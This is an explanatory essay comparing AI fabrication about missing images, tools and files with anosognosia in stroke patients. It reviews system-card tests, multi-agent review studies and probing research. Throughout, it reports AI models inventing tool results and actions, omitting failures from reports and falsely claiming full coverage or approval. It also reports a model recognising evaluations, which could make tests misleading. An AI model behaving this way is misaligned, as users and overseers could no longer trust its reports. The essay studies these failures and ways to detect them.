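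Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning the tests by removing every question that any of the models being compared can answer without its image. For three of the tests, this left about a quarter of the questions. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full MicroVQA test to 15.4% on the 240 questions that remained.

These figures exaggerate how many of the questions are flawed. If three models guessed at random among five options, the chance that at least one of them would answer a given question correctly is

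1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

Cleaning would therefore remove about half of the questions even from a perfect test. It also leaves only questions that all three models got wrong when given just the text, and the wording of many of these may suggest a wrong answer. This could be why GPT-5.1 did worse than the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models used in the cleaning, which seems right.

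A model may also ignore an image that it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can detect this from a single answer, and instead compares the model's answers to the same question with and without the image. If the model describes a patient's lungs the same way both times, the X-ray probably had little influence. The comparison can mislead, though, because a healthy patient's X-ray may confirm what the model would have said anyway.

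A composite system can make the same comparison before it answers. Asadi and colleagues describe a companion study of AI models that interpret heart images, in which a controlling program rephrased questions and checked whether the answers changed when the image was removed. The individual models still produced mirages, but the system produced none, and its diagnoses were as accurate as before. The extra runs take time and computing power, but the check does not depend on the reporting component detecting a problem.

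### Assuming there is an image and guessing without one

To find questions that can be answered without their images, test designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the image out and not mentioning it. On all three tests they used, GPT-5.1 got fewer questions right when asked to guess. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 of the 30 academic subjects when the missing image wasn't mentioned, worse in five and equally well in two.

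This is odd, because the model had no image in either case, and the instruction to guess described its situation accurately. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two ways. When told to guess, it relies cautiously on obvious clues and general knowledge. When it answers as if there were an image, it makes up one that fits the question, and in doing so draws on subtler patterns in the wording.

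Describing a likely microscope slide might help the model choose an answer, much as writing out the steps of a sum does. But the instruction to guess also required a written reason and made the question look less like versions that may have been in the model's training data. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images rose when the request included the test's name, which suggests that familiarity matters. Adding a sentence of similar length that did not mention the image would help separate these explanations.

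GPT-5.1 gave more correct answers when it behaved as though it had seen an image than when it was asked to guess without one. Whatever the cause, test designers who ask a model to guess will miss some of the questions it can answer without the image. Accuracy is also a poor way to tell a guess from a confabulation.

### OpenAI's training to admit failure

By the time the Stanford study appeared, OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 against this kind of failure. The *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, describes how its predecessor, o3, sometimes invented actions and experiences. An early version of o3, for example, said it had run code on a laptop. OpenAI calls this deception, which it defines as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The definition does not mention intent, so it covers confabulation as well as lying.

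OpenAI gave partly or wholly impossible tasks to gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and rewarded it for admitting what it could not do. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as a lack of network access. In others, OpenAI disabled a tool such as the web browser or made it return error codes. It also removed essential material from requests, such as an image the prompt asked about.

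OpenAI then tested the model on similar problems. For the missing-image test, it removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The table gives the share of replies that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing charts | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |

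These large improvements show that a model need not fabricate whenever something is missing. The special training's contribution is less clear, because gpt-5-thinking differed from o3 in other ways too. The tests also closely resembled the training. On AbstentionBench, an outside test of whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer, the share of such questions that the model recognised rose only from 44% to 53%. The training may therefore have taught the model to handle particular kinds of missing input more than to notice missing input in general.

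The most deception remained in coding, perhaps because the obstacles there are harder to notice. A programming task can fail at any of many steps, and some of the work may succeed, whereas a missing chart is absent from the start. Even so, gpt-5-thinking did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations representative of ordinary use. An automated monitor checked the models' written reasoning and flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. When OpenAI tested the monitor on a separate collection of conversations, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it flagged 84% of the deceptive replies. The 81% figure depends on how common deception was in that collection. If deception is rarer in ordinary use, a larger share of the flagged replies will be false alarms, so the drop from 4.8% to 2.1% is more informative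 than either percentage alone.

### Why GPT-5 models still described missing images

In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking fabricated answers for only 9% of missing charts, but the following March, Asadi and colleagues found high mirage rates in GPT-5 models. These results are compatible because the tests differed in several ways.

OpenAI's 9% applies only to a model that reasons before it answers. Asadi and colleagues also tested GPT models with reasoning turned off. Without that step, a model has no chance to work out, before it starts replying, that the image is missing.

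The questions also differed. A question about a chart often asks for a specific value, which is hard to give without the chart, but a routine chest X-ray report would suit many patients. A model that has learned to admit that a chart is missing may not admit that an X-ray is missing.

The two groups also counted different replies. OpenAI counted those it classified as deceptive, while Asadi and colleagues counted every reply that mentioned neither a missing image nor any uncertainty. A one-word answer of "kidney" to a question about a missing slide would count as a mirage but might not count as deceptive.

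Asadi and colleagues tested models through the API with no additional instructions, and found that models noticed missing images more often in the chat apps. They also found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones, so an improvement in one version may not last into the next.

The reasoning setting and the narrow range of the training seem to be the most likely causes. Running the same version of GPT-5 on both sets of questions and grading every reply both ways would show how much each difference matters. Until someone does this, it would be a mistake to treat 9% as GPT-5's general rate of fabrication for missing images, or 60% as the rate a typical chat app user would encounter.

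### Anthropic's tests with unavailable tools

Anthropic calls a reply an "input hallucination" when it treats missing material as present. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One asks the model to do something that requires a tool it does not have, such as running code or searching a database. The other refers to an attachment that is absent or contains an unfilled placeholder.

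According to the summary, Mythos Preview avoided fabrication on 84.8% of the prompts about unavailable tools and 93.8% of those with missing material. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided it on only 26.0% of the tool prompts, and the older Opus 4.5 on 35.1%. With 500 prompts, chance is unlikely to explain the newer Opus model's lower score. Asadi and colleagues similarly found that some newer models did worse than older ones when images were missing.

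Even Mythos Preview fabricated something on about 15% of the prompts about tools. These prompts are designed to provoke fabrication, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. But an agent may call tools hundreds of times in a long task, so even a small rate per call could affect many tasks.

The earlier Claude models often wrote out a request to a tool followed by an invented result, in the format the surrounding software would have used if the tool had run. This failure is particularly hard to catch because a user would reasonably take the text for a record of real work. The model could be misled as well, and if it later summarized an invented database result accurately, the summary would still be false.

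Mythos Preview more often said that it did not have the tool and offered another way to help. As a further safeguard, a developer can have the surrounding software display tool results and mark each genuine one in a way the model cannot reproduce. An invented result will then lack this mark, but that helps only if the user, or a program acting for the user, checks for the mark.

### Inventing a result and leaving out a failure

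OpenAI continued to test for these problems as its models improved. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, includes tests of deception in coding and of how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reviewed their system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). According to the card's summary, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI attributes this finding to two tests with obstacles such as a missing file.

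Leaving out an obstacle is different from inventing a result. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug and run the tests, but the test file is missing. If the agent replies that all 40 tests passed, it has invented a result. If it replies only that it fixed the bug and explains the change, every sentence may be true, but the programmer may still wrongly believe that the tests ran and the fix works. Only the first reply contains a false statement, so only the first can be a confabulation.

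The two failures need different checks. Comparing each claim with the tool log would expose the false claim about the 40 tests, but not the omission in the second reply. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to start from the log, list everything that failed and see whether the report mentions it. This is harder to automate because agents often recover from small errors, and a report that listed every one would be unreadable, so someone has to decide which failures the user needs to know about.

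Some of the measurements do not separate invention from omission. The Phantom-0 judge checked only whether an answer mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a long invented description and a vague answer that left out the problem would count equally. Training a model to score well on a benchmark for invented results could also make omissions more common, since the model can avoid false claims about tests by not mentioning them. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-6.2, but the possibility is a reason to measure both.

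Mowshowitz doubts the reassuring part of OpenAI's summary. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, and he expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so scores may stay similar even if behaviour has declined. If models report obstacles more carefully when they suspect a test, they would omit them more often in ordinary work than the tests indicate. Comparing reports with logs from real tasks would be a better guide.

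OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models often had the information but left it out unless prompted to include it. An instruction to report every obstacle would help less if a model never received the error message.

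## Reports assembled from the work of several agents

A model that merges other agents' findings has only what those agents pass on. In Fukui's arrangement, the five workers might receive sections 1–2, 3–4, 5, 6 and 7–8 of an eight-section document. Only three of the 28 possible pairs of sections would then have both sections assigned to the same worker. No worker could compare the sections in the other 25 pairs, which include every pair of sections that are far apart.

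The merging step could still catch a contradiction if both workers mentioned the relevant clauses. But reviewers mostly report problems. In Fukui's licensing agreement, the indemnity cap and the exemption for data breaches in a distant section are each fine on their own, so neither worker has much reason to mention them. The merging step could then accurately report that no worker found an error. If it reports that the agreement is sound, it is also making a claim about how the sections fit together, which no agent checked.

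### Fukui's experiment

Fukui, a psychiatrist, planted four contradictions in each of four documents: a fund prospectus, a licensing agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. Ten model configurations reviewed each document ten times with one agent reading everything, and ten times with five workers. Fukui measured the loss as

loss = 1 − (share found by five workers / share found by one agent).

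When one agent read the whole document, nine of the ten configurations found between 62% and 79% of the contradictions. When the document was divided among several agents, those nine found between 0% and 26%, and Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 found none. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned on had the smallest relative drop, 65.9%. The tenth configuration, Llama 3.3 70B, found only about 4% even with the whole document, so its score could not fall much.

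These runs had a fault. The software assigned sections using labels from a generic technical specification, which did not match the actual sections of the four documents. Fukui discovered this after collecting the data, and then repeated the test on two documents with correct labels, having decided beforehand how to interpret the result. Opus 4.7 without reasoning found 70 of 80 contradictions (87.5%) as a single agent and 12 of 80 (15.0%) as five workers:

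loss = 1 − 15.0 / 87.5 ≈ 82.9%.

This is about the same as the model's loss in the main runs, so the wrong labels are unlikely to have caused the loss. However, the repeat covered only one model, and the loss varied from 94.3% on the prospectus to 71.4% on the clinical specification. Fukui suggests that one worker may have received both halves of some contradictions in the clinical specification, but this conflicts with Fukui's report of checking that every contradiction was split between workers.

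Dividing the document may not have been the only reason the agents missed contradictions. The instructions did not tell workers about one another, yet in some transcripts the agents discuss their group and an absent member called Emma. If these discussions distracted them, they might have missed contradictions that they had the information to find.

Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, had three agents each read a whole credit memo of about 1,100 words and check two of six requirements, while a single agent checked all six. On three of the four models the team caught more defects than the single agent, and on the fourth both caught nearly everything. The memos were much easier to take in than a long contract, but the result suggests that Fukui's losses came mainly from hiding parts of the document rather than from using several agents.

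### Missed contradictions and false alarms

An agent that reports few contradictions may be unable to tell a faulty document from a clean one, or it may need a lot of evidence before it reports anything. Signal-detection theory separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of real defects that a reviewer reports, and F the share of clean cases in which it reports a defect anyway. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

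c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2,

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and lower rates become negative. The sensitivity, d′, is zero when a reviewer reports defects equally often whether or not they exist. The criterion, c, is higher when the reviewer needs more evidence before reporting.

To measure false alarms, Fukui also gave the five workers versions of the documents without the contradictions. For Opus 4.7 with reasoning, the hit rate H was about 26% and the false-alarm rate F about 10%, after a small correction for low counts. Their z values, −0.63 and −1.29, give a d′ of 0.66 and a c of 0.96. The table shows the results for Anthropic's models when five workers shared the document.

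| Model | Contradictions missed | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 94.4% | 1.0% | 0.59 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 97.5% | 1.0% | 0.25 | 2.03 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 94.4% | 4.2% | 0.12 | 1.62 |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 86.2% | 6.2% | 0.42 | 1.29 |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 73.8% | 9.4% | 0.66 | 0.96 |

Fukui argues that newer models both miss less and raise more false alarms because their criterion has fallen while their sensitivity has stayed roughly flat. The table only partly supports this. The criterion rises before it falls, and sensitivity climbs from 0.12 to 0.66 over the last three rows, so the latest model seems to be better at spotting contradictions as well as more prone to report them. Fukui also attributes the shift to Anthropic's alignment training, but successive models differ in many other ways, and the last two rows are the same model. Fukui added the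 analysis after seeing the pattern in the results, and the highest false-alarm rate comes from nine cases out of 96.

Fukui gives no d′ for single agents, so the analysis does not directly show how dividing the document affected sensitivity. But it is hard to believe that only the criterion changed. Opus 4.7 with reasoning found 77% of the contradictions as a single agent, and a d′ of only 0.66 in that condition would have required a false-alarm rate of about 53%.

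Liu measured d′ and c with and without dividing the checks among agents. On the three models where the calculation was possible, d′ did not change significantly but c fell by 0.20 to 0.33, so the teams flagged defects more readily but were not clearly better at recognising them. Some false alarms occurred because agents had not been shown what the others were checking. The team built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised 15 false alarms, mostly because the agent checking statements of income flagged a housing allowance that fell under another agent's requirement. When Liu showed each agent the others' requirements, the number fell to three.

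### Private notes about a one-sided contract

Fukui claims that some runs resemble anosodiaphoria, in which a patient knows of a deficit but is unconcerned, more than anosognosia. In one review of the licensing agreement, Opus 4.7 with reasoning missed all four contradictions. Yet each agent was privately asked about its state twice per run, and one had described the contract as "mutual on the surface" but actually one-sided, noting that this became visible only when several sections were compared. The final report approved the team's work and praised the collaboration. Fukui concludes that the model saw the fault but did not treat it as something to report.

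The private note describes a different fault from the planted ones, which are pairs of clauses that cannot both hold. According to the note, the liability cap and the ownership terms favour the same party, but a contract can do that without contradicting itself. A client would certainly want to know that the terms are one-sided, but the note does not show that any agent had noticed that the exemption for data breaches undid the cap.

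The comparison also places the deficit in the thing observed rather than in the observer. A patient with anosodiaphoria knows about their own paralysis. The agents' deficit was that each had received only part of the agreement. A report that admitted this and approved the agreement anyway would be closer to anosodiaphoria. When a report shows no sign that the reading was partial, anosognosia seems the better comparison, although the agents' unawareness was more excusable than that of most patients, because nobody had told them the document was divided.

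It is also unclear how often this happens. Fukui tried to count the reports that gave false reassurance, using an automated judge with three versions of its instructions. Across the three versions, only 17% to 50% of the judge's positive verdicts agreed with hand-labelled examples. A keyword search did no better, because a word such as "resolved" often appeared in sentences that raised a problem. Fukui therefore gives no rate, and the claim rests on a few transcripts.

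The judge's low precision does not undermine the detection results, because Fukui used a separate judge for those. That judge had the answer key and only had to check whether a report identified a particular contradiction. But it read just the first 8,000 characters of each report, so it would have missed any contradiction identified later.

### Where the conflicting facts go missing

In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 numerical conflicts in collections of legal documents for agents to review. They recorded which figures the agents read, which ones the workers passed on, and what the final report flagged. In one condition a single agent did everything, and in another a lead agent had to delegate all the reading.

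Together, the workers read both conflicting figures 68.7% of the time, compared with 50.2% for single agents. But the final reports assembled from their work flagged only 13.2% of the conflicts, compared with 16.2% for single agents. Of the 301 pairs of conflicting figures the workers had read, only 106 appeared in full in the messages they sent on.

Delegated reviews did much better when one worker had read both figures. In those cases they flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, against 22.5% for single agents on the same cases. When the figures were split between workers, delegated reviews flagged 10.0% and single agents 18.9%. By Fukui's formula, the loss is about 47% in the split cases and only about 19% overall. Both are well below what Fukui found, so a loss of "two thirds or more" is not a general law of delegation. The single agents also missed most conflicts themselves, which left less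 room for a loss.

Better messages would not solve everything, because the lead agent often had both conflicting figures and did not connect them. It flagged 72.2% of the conflicts when both figures came through one worker, but only 17.1% when they came from different workers. Single agents flagged 33.3% and 28.6% of the same two sets of cases, so a difference in difficulty explains little of the gap.

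### Failed and unfinished work

Delegation can also hide that a task failed. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested systems in which the controller receives only each worker's final answer. One worker could not open a World Bank page because the site blocks automated visitors. It did not mention this, so the controller kept sending requests that ran into the same block. On facts too recent for the models to have learned in training, single agents averaged 75% accuracy, while controllers that had to delegate averaged 66%. Telling workers to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

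A controller may also finish before its workers do. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) analysed 1,266 web-research questions and found that in 22.0% of them the system settled on an answer while at least one worker was still running. Accuracy on those questions was 52.2%, compared with 81.6% where no worker had failed or was still running. Hard questions probably slow workers down and also lead to more wrong answers, so answering early may account for only part of the difference.

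*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which each agent had private files and often a different employer. Lead agents routinely submitted their work before other agents had replied. One lead listed an expert's report as "not provided" without ever contacting the agent that had it. This is the reverse of the GPT-5 chest X-ray case, since the file existed and the agent wrote as if it did not. In a contract negotiation, an agent announced "Approved and filed", but its lead found no record of any approval. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They do not estimate how common each failure is.

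The best evidence on rates comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave six models five file-review tasks and either required or prohibited subagents, which the main agent starts itself. They counted a review as incomplete if the agents had read nothing from at least one file, and as misleading if it was incomplete and the report either claimed full coverage or did not disclose the gap.

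| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 | 342 | 195 |
| Share of incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reviews, of 600 | 276 | 183 |

The agents that delegated produced a third fewer misleading reviews, despite looking less honest in the third row, because far more of their reviews were complete. When they did leave a gap, however, their reports almost never disclosed it.

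Delegation helped to find defects in this study but hurt in Fukui's, most likely because the single agents here left many files unread and additional agents could read them. Additional agents help much less with finding a contradiction between two sections that a single agent would have read anyway. The controller also matters. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its Opus 5 model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

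### Designs that keep the whole document in view

If a document is short enough for one model, the simplest remedy is to give all of it to the agent that merges the findings. *ReviewGrounder* (2026) does this for reviews of scientific papers, giving the merging agent the full paper along with the other agents' output. Zhang and colleagues found that the most conflicts were flagged, 24.2%, when the lead agent could read the documents itself and give workers overlapping shares. The overlap probably contributed little to this result. Two of the three models delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and their workers hardly ever passed on both figures. Most of the improvement came from the third, Claude Haiku 5.5, which always delegated and whose share of conflicts flagged rose from 15.8% to 30.1%.

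For longer material, agents can share facts as they read. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes agents that write messages to a store they can all search. In one example, an agent working through software documentation noted at step 2 that an installer had shrunk files from 960 MB to 400 MB. At step 218, another agent read a passage that gave the reduced size as 720 MB, found the earlier message in the store and reported the contradiction. A single agent working alone missed it. This worked because the first agent wrote down a figure that no one yet had reason to doubt, which the workers in Zhang and colleagues' study often failed to do. One example does not show how often agents will record such details.

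A system can also treat disagreement between a partial and a full reading as a warning. *EviSearch* (2026), which extracts data from reports of clinical trials, has one agent read the whole publication and another read only the pages that a search selects. A person decides where their results differ, so mistakes that both agents make will still get through.

False reports of finished work are easier to catch when the work can be tested. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a program-translation system that accepts a worker's "DONE" only after a separate validator has checked the result. A contract review has no such test, but the software could at least list which pairs of sections some agent had read together. For the eight-section contract, it would list three of the 28 pairs, and the user could see that the report had no basis for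 calling the whole agreement consistent.

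## Knowledge of a deficit that does not reach the report

Fukui's agents missed most of the contradictions in their contracts because no agent had read both halves. By contrast, some patients who deny a disability behave in ways that suggest they have registered it. Langer and Bogousslavsky mention patients who deny being paralysed but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Neuropsychologists call this implicit awareness, as opposed to explicit awareness, which a person can put into words.

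### Patients who act as if they know

Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, tested 12 patients who did not acknowledge that one of their arms was paralysed. They asked the patients to pick up five large objects, including an umbrella, a saucepan and a tea tray with six glasses, and hold them level. A person with two working arms can hold an end in each hand, but a person with one has to grip the middle. All 12 patients said they could use both hands. The researchers then measured where the working hand gripped each object, from 0% at the near end to 50% at the centre.

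Five patients averaged more than 25%, the cut-off for implicit awareness. Two others gripped every object at the end, as if the other hand were about to take the other side. The remaining five were in between, and tended to grip the umbrella or a long rod well in from the end, but not the smaller objects. One of the five who passed the cut-off averaged only 25.2%, so the patients do not divide neatly into those who knew and those who did not.

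Neglect alone is unlikely to explain why some patients gripped the near end. Moro and colleagues tested this by giving the task to five patients who had neglect but knew they were paralysed. These patients gripped the objects close to the centre.

Habit is harder to rule out. The patients had lived with one working arm for between 22 and 177 days, and may have learned to lift things by the middle with one hand without knowing about the paralysis. The five who passed the cut-off were tested an average of 97 days after their strokes, compared with 58 days for the other seven. With so few patients, this difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect if practice mattered.

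Speech and action can also disagree in the opposite direction. When interviewed, one patient acknowledged nearly all of his paralysis, scoring 1 on a scale where 23 means complete unawareness. But he said he would lift the objects with both hands, and he gripped most of them at one end.

Moro and colleagues also asked the 12 patients to try two-handed actions such as tying a knot and dealing cards. Some patients recognise a deficit only when they attempt something that exposes it, which researchers call emergent awareness. Three patients met the study's criterion for it, including both who had gripped every object at the end. Across the group, patients who did better on one task tended to do worse on the other (r = −0.68).

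The number three means little, because the criterion was a score in the top quarter of the group, which would pick out about three of the 12 patients however much they noticed. The negative correlation is more informative, because it suggests that adjusting to a paralysed arm and noticing a failure with it are separate abilities, although 12 patients are too few to be sure.

Other studies found that what patients say can differ from what they do. In *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010) gave 30 people with right-hemisphere damage a questionnaire about their abilities and a set of tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one. Some patients' answers did not match how they approached the tasks. Feedback may affect explicit awareness, measured by the questionnaire, differently from implicit awareness, measured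 by the tasks.

But some patients show no sign of hidden knowledge. Garbarini, Piedimonte and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociations and similarities in motor intention and motor awareness*, compared two paralysed patients who knew about their paralysis with two who did not. When asked to clap, the aware patients laid the paralysed hand open on the table and clapped against it with the working hand. The unaware patients moved only the working hand, as if the other were meeting it. They made no allowance for the paralysis in any of the six tasks where a one-handed method was possible. Two patients are too few to show how common this is, but they are evidence against the idea that everyone who denies paralysis secretly knows about it.

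*Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2010) reports reaction-time evidence from 14 patients with left-sided paralysis, seven of whom denied it. The patients heard or read short sentences and had to hold back the word that would naturally complete each one. Sentences about disability slowed the unaware patients more than other unpleasant sentences did, and this difference was larger than in the aware patients. Six of the seven showed the effect individually, even though they said the sentences about disability did not apply to them. *Implicit Selective Attention* describes a similar study from 2007, in which words related to paralysis were more distracting for patients who denied being paralysed than for healthy people.

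The delay may not measure knowledge, since the aware patients certainly knew they were paralysed and the sentences slowed them less. It might instead reflect a conflict between something the patient has registered and what they believe. Or doctors and relatives might have made the topic upsetting by repeatedly bringing up a paralysis the patient did not think they had, which could cause a delay whether or not the patient had registered it.

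A patient may also describe their paralysis correctly and deny it moments later, as Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025) note in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. If an interview and a test of behaviour take place at different times, an apparent case of implicit awareness may only be a change of mind. Moro and colleagues' lifting task is less open to this objection because the patients said how many hands they would use to pick up objects and then picked up the same objects.

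Together, the experiments make it likely that some patients register something about a paralysis they deny. They don't establish what proportion of patients do, or whether this amounts to knowing that an arm is paralysed.

### Looking inside a model

Researchers can look for unreported information in an AI model more directly, because they can apply a probe to its activations. For each possible label k, a linear probe calculates

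score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k),

where h is the list of activations, w(k) is a list of weights that the probe has learned for that label, and b(k) is a constant. The label with the highest score is the probe's answer. Researchers train the probe on examples with known labels and then test it on new ones. If it does well, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. For example, Dalton's probes detected carried digits in Olmo's activations, but altering those digits rarely changed the model's answer.

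Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, used probes to study models with a deliberately introduced defect. The researchers, at the University of Tokyo, chose quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In its simplest form, it replaces each weight w with

s × round(w / s),

where s is the size of the rounding step. If s is 0.1, weights of 0.187 and 0.234 both become 0.2. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, so a 4-bit model has lost much of the detail in its weights.

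Izawa and colleagues tested four open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters: two Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B. They asked each model whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights used. They prepared 240 versions of the questions, with the answer options in different orders, and did not let the models reason before answering.

The models could not reliably report whether they were quantized. Their answers were much the same at 8 bits as at 16. At 4 bits, the smaller Qwen3 model reported being quantized more often, but the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Qwen3 hardly changed. The 4-bit results also varied widely between compression methods, so the change in one model is weak evidence that it detected its quantization.

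Izawa and colleagues then looked for traces of quantization, first in the models' answers. They collected answers to 3,000 questions from the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. They fed these to the 16-bit version and trained a probe on its activations to identify which version had written each answer. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%, so the text contained little sign of the defect. For Gemma, the probe identified 47.6% of the 4-bit answers but only 29.8% of the 8-bit ones.

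The second probe read the activations of each version as it processed a question. It did no better than chance before the first quantized layer, because quantization had not yet changed anything. Immediately after that layer, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. It fell in the last third of the network but stayed above 80%. The models' answers did not distinguish the three versions, even though their activations did.

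### Learning to recognise a compression method

Since the information was present, Izawa and colleagues tried to train the models to report it. They used a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model without changing the original ones. They trained one adapter to work with all three versions of a model, gave each version identical text, and rewarded the correct bit-width. Because the text was identical, the adapter could identify the bit-width only from differences in the activations.

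On the compression method used in training, the adapter's accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100% on all 80 wordings of the question, including 20 that the researchers had kept out of training. But the adapter failed on compression methods that were not used in training. For versions compressed to 8 bits by an unfamiliar method, the answer was always 16-bit. Even within the same method, changing the number of weights that shared a rounding step greatly reduced accuracy. Training on two methods did not solve the problem.

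The adapter seems to have learned to recognise particular compressed copies rather than damage in general. Quantization alters the same weights in the same way every time a model runs, so it may shift the activations in a consistent direction. A classifier can learn to label that direction "8-bit" without measuring how well the model works. After training, the compressed models described themselves as quantized or abnormal more often, but so did the intact 16-bit versions.

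This also affects how to interpret the near-perfect probe. It identified which of three known copies was running, which is a weaker result than detecting an impairment. For the probe, Izawa and colleagues used a method called GPTQ, which lowered the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks less than the other methods did. An 8-bit model may have almost no faults that a user would notice, whereas a patient who says that a paralysed arm moves is wrong about something far more obvious.

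Larger models, or models that can reason before answering, might do better. Izawa and colleagues suggest training a model to remember what its normal activations look like and to report departures from them. That would be closer to detecting a fault, because it would not require a separate label for each possible cause. It could also produce false alarms, since a model's activations vary with the topic as well as with its condition.

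### Known and unknown names

A signal inside a model can also control what the model says. In 2025, Anthropic researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a question about a person. They found features that by default favour saying that it doesn't know. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features that respond to known names suppress these default features, and Claude answers. When the name is unfamiliar, such as Michael Batkin, the default features stay active and Claude declines.

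When the researchers then artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Michael Batkin played chess. This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because changing the features changed the answer. The result also suggests how some fabrications arise. Claude may recognise a name without knowing the fact the user asked for. If the name is familiar enough to switch off the default, Claude may answer anyway.

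In that case Claude has a working signal, but it tracks whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether Claude knows the answer. Claude would need a better signal, perhaps one that depended on whether it had retrieved the particular fact, because making it more willing to act on the existing one would not help.

The tracing examples do not show how many of Claude's fabrications begin this way. The mechanism is also unlikely to help when the model is asked to interpret a chest X-ray that is missing, because the request contains no unfamiliar name and the model may know a lot about chest X-rays in general. To detect the problem, the model would need a signal for whether an image had arrived.

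### Showing patients their own failures

Doctors trying to restore awareness in patients who deny their paralysis got one of the most striking results with a short video. *Restoring awareness* (Besharati, Crucianelli and Fotopoulou, 2014) describes the case, which Fotopoulou and other colleagues first reported in 2009. LM, a 76-year-old woman, had severe left-sided paralysis after a stroke. She said she could walk and clap, and that she had been washing and dressing herself without help. The researchers filmed her answering questions about her paralysis and played her a 90-second clip.

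LM's view changed immediately. She said she had not been very realistic and that watching the video had changed her mind. She was still aware of the paralysis a month later. Her depression score had risen above average, which makes it less likely that she had merely learned what the researchers wanted to hear.

Patients typically go on denying their paralysis when an examiner brings the paralysed arm into their good field of view, so seeing the arm is not usually enough to produce this effect. Besharati and colleagues offer two explanations, though LM's case does not show which is correct. The video showed LM as another person would see her, and patients sometimes judge their condition better from that perspective. It also let her watch without trying to move, so her intention to move could not create a false sense that she had moved.

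*Another perspective on anosognosia* (2015) describes two more patients. One watched videos over several sessions, first about the arm and then about the leg. The other had a single session that included videos of themselves and of someone else. According to *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease*, these patients were 15 and 89 days past their strokes. Both improved dramatically immediately after watching, but the improvement did not automatically extend to every activity.

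Many patients recover awareness without treatment, which makes single cases hard to interpret. Besharati and colleagues cite a study of 58 people with right-hemisphere strokes in which 38% were unaware of their paralysis three days after the stroke and 18% after a week. Spontaneous recovery could explain why LM was still aware a month later, but it is unlikely to explain a change that happened during a 90-second clip. It is also less likely to explain the change in the patient at 89 days, who had already been unaware for much longer than most.

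The evidence for treatment in general is thin. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, found nine studies published since 2006, with 24 patients in total and no randomised trial. Video replay and training that made patients analyse their own failed actions looked the most promising. Treatments designed for neglect did little for awareness of paralysis. In one patient, glasses that shift the visual field improved neglect but did not change the denial of paralysis.

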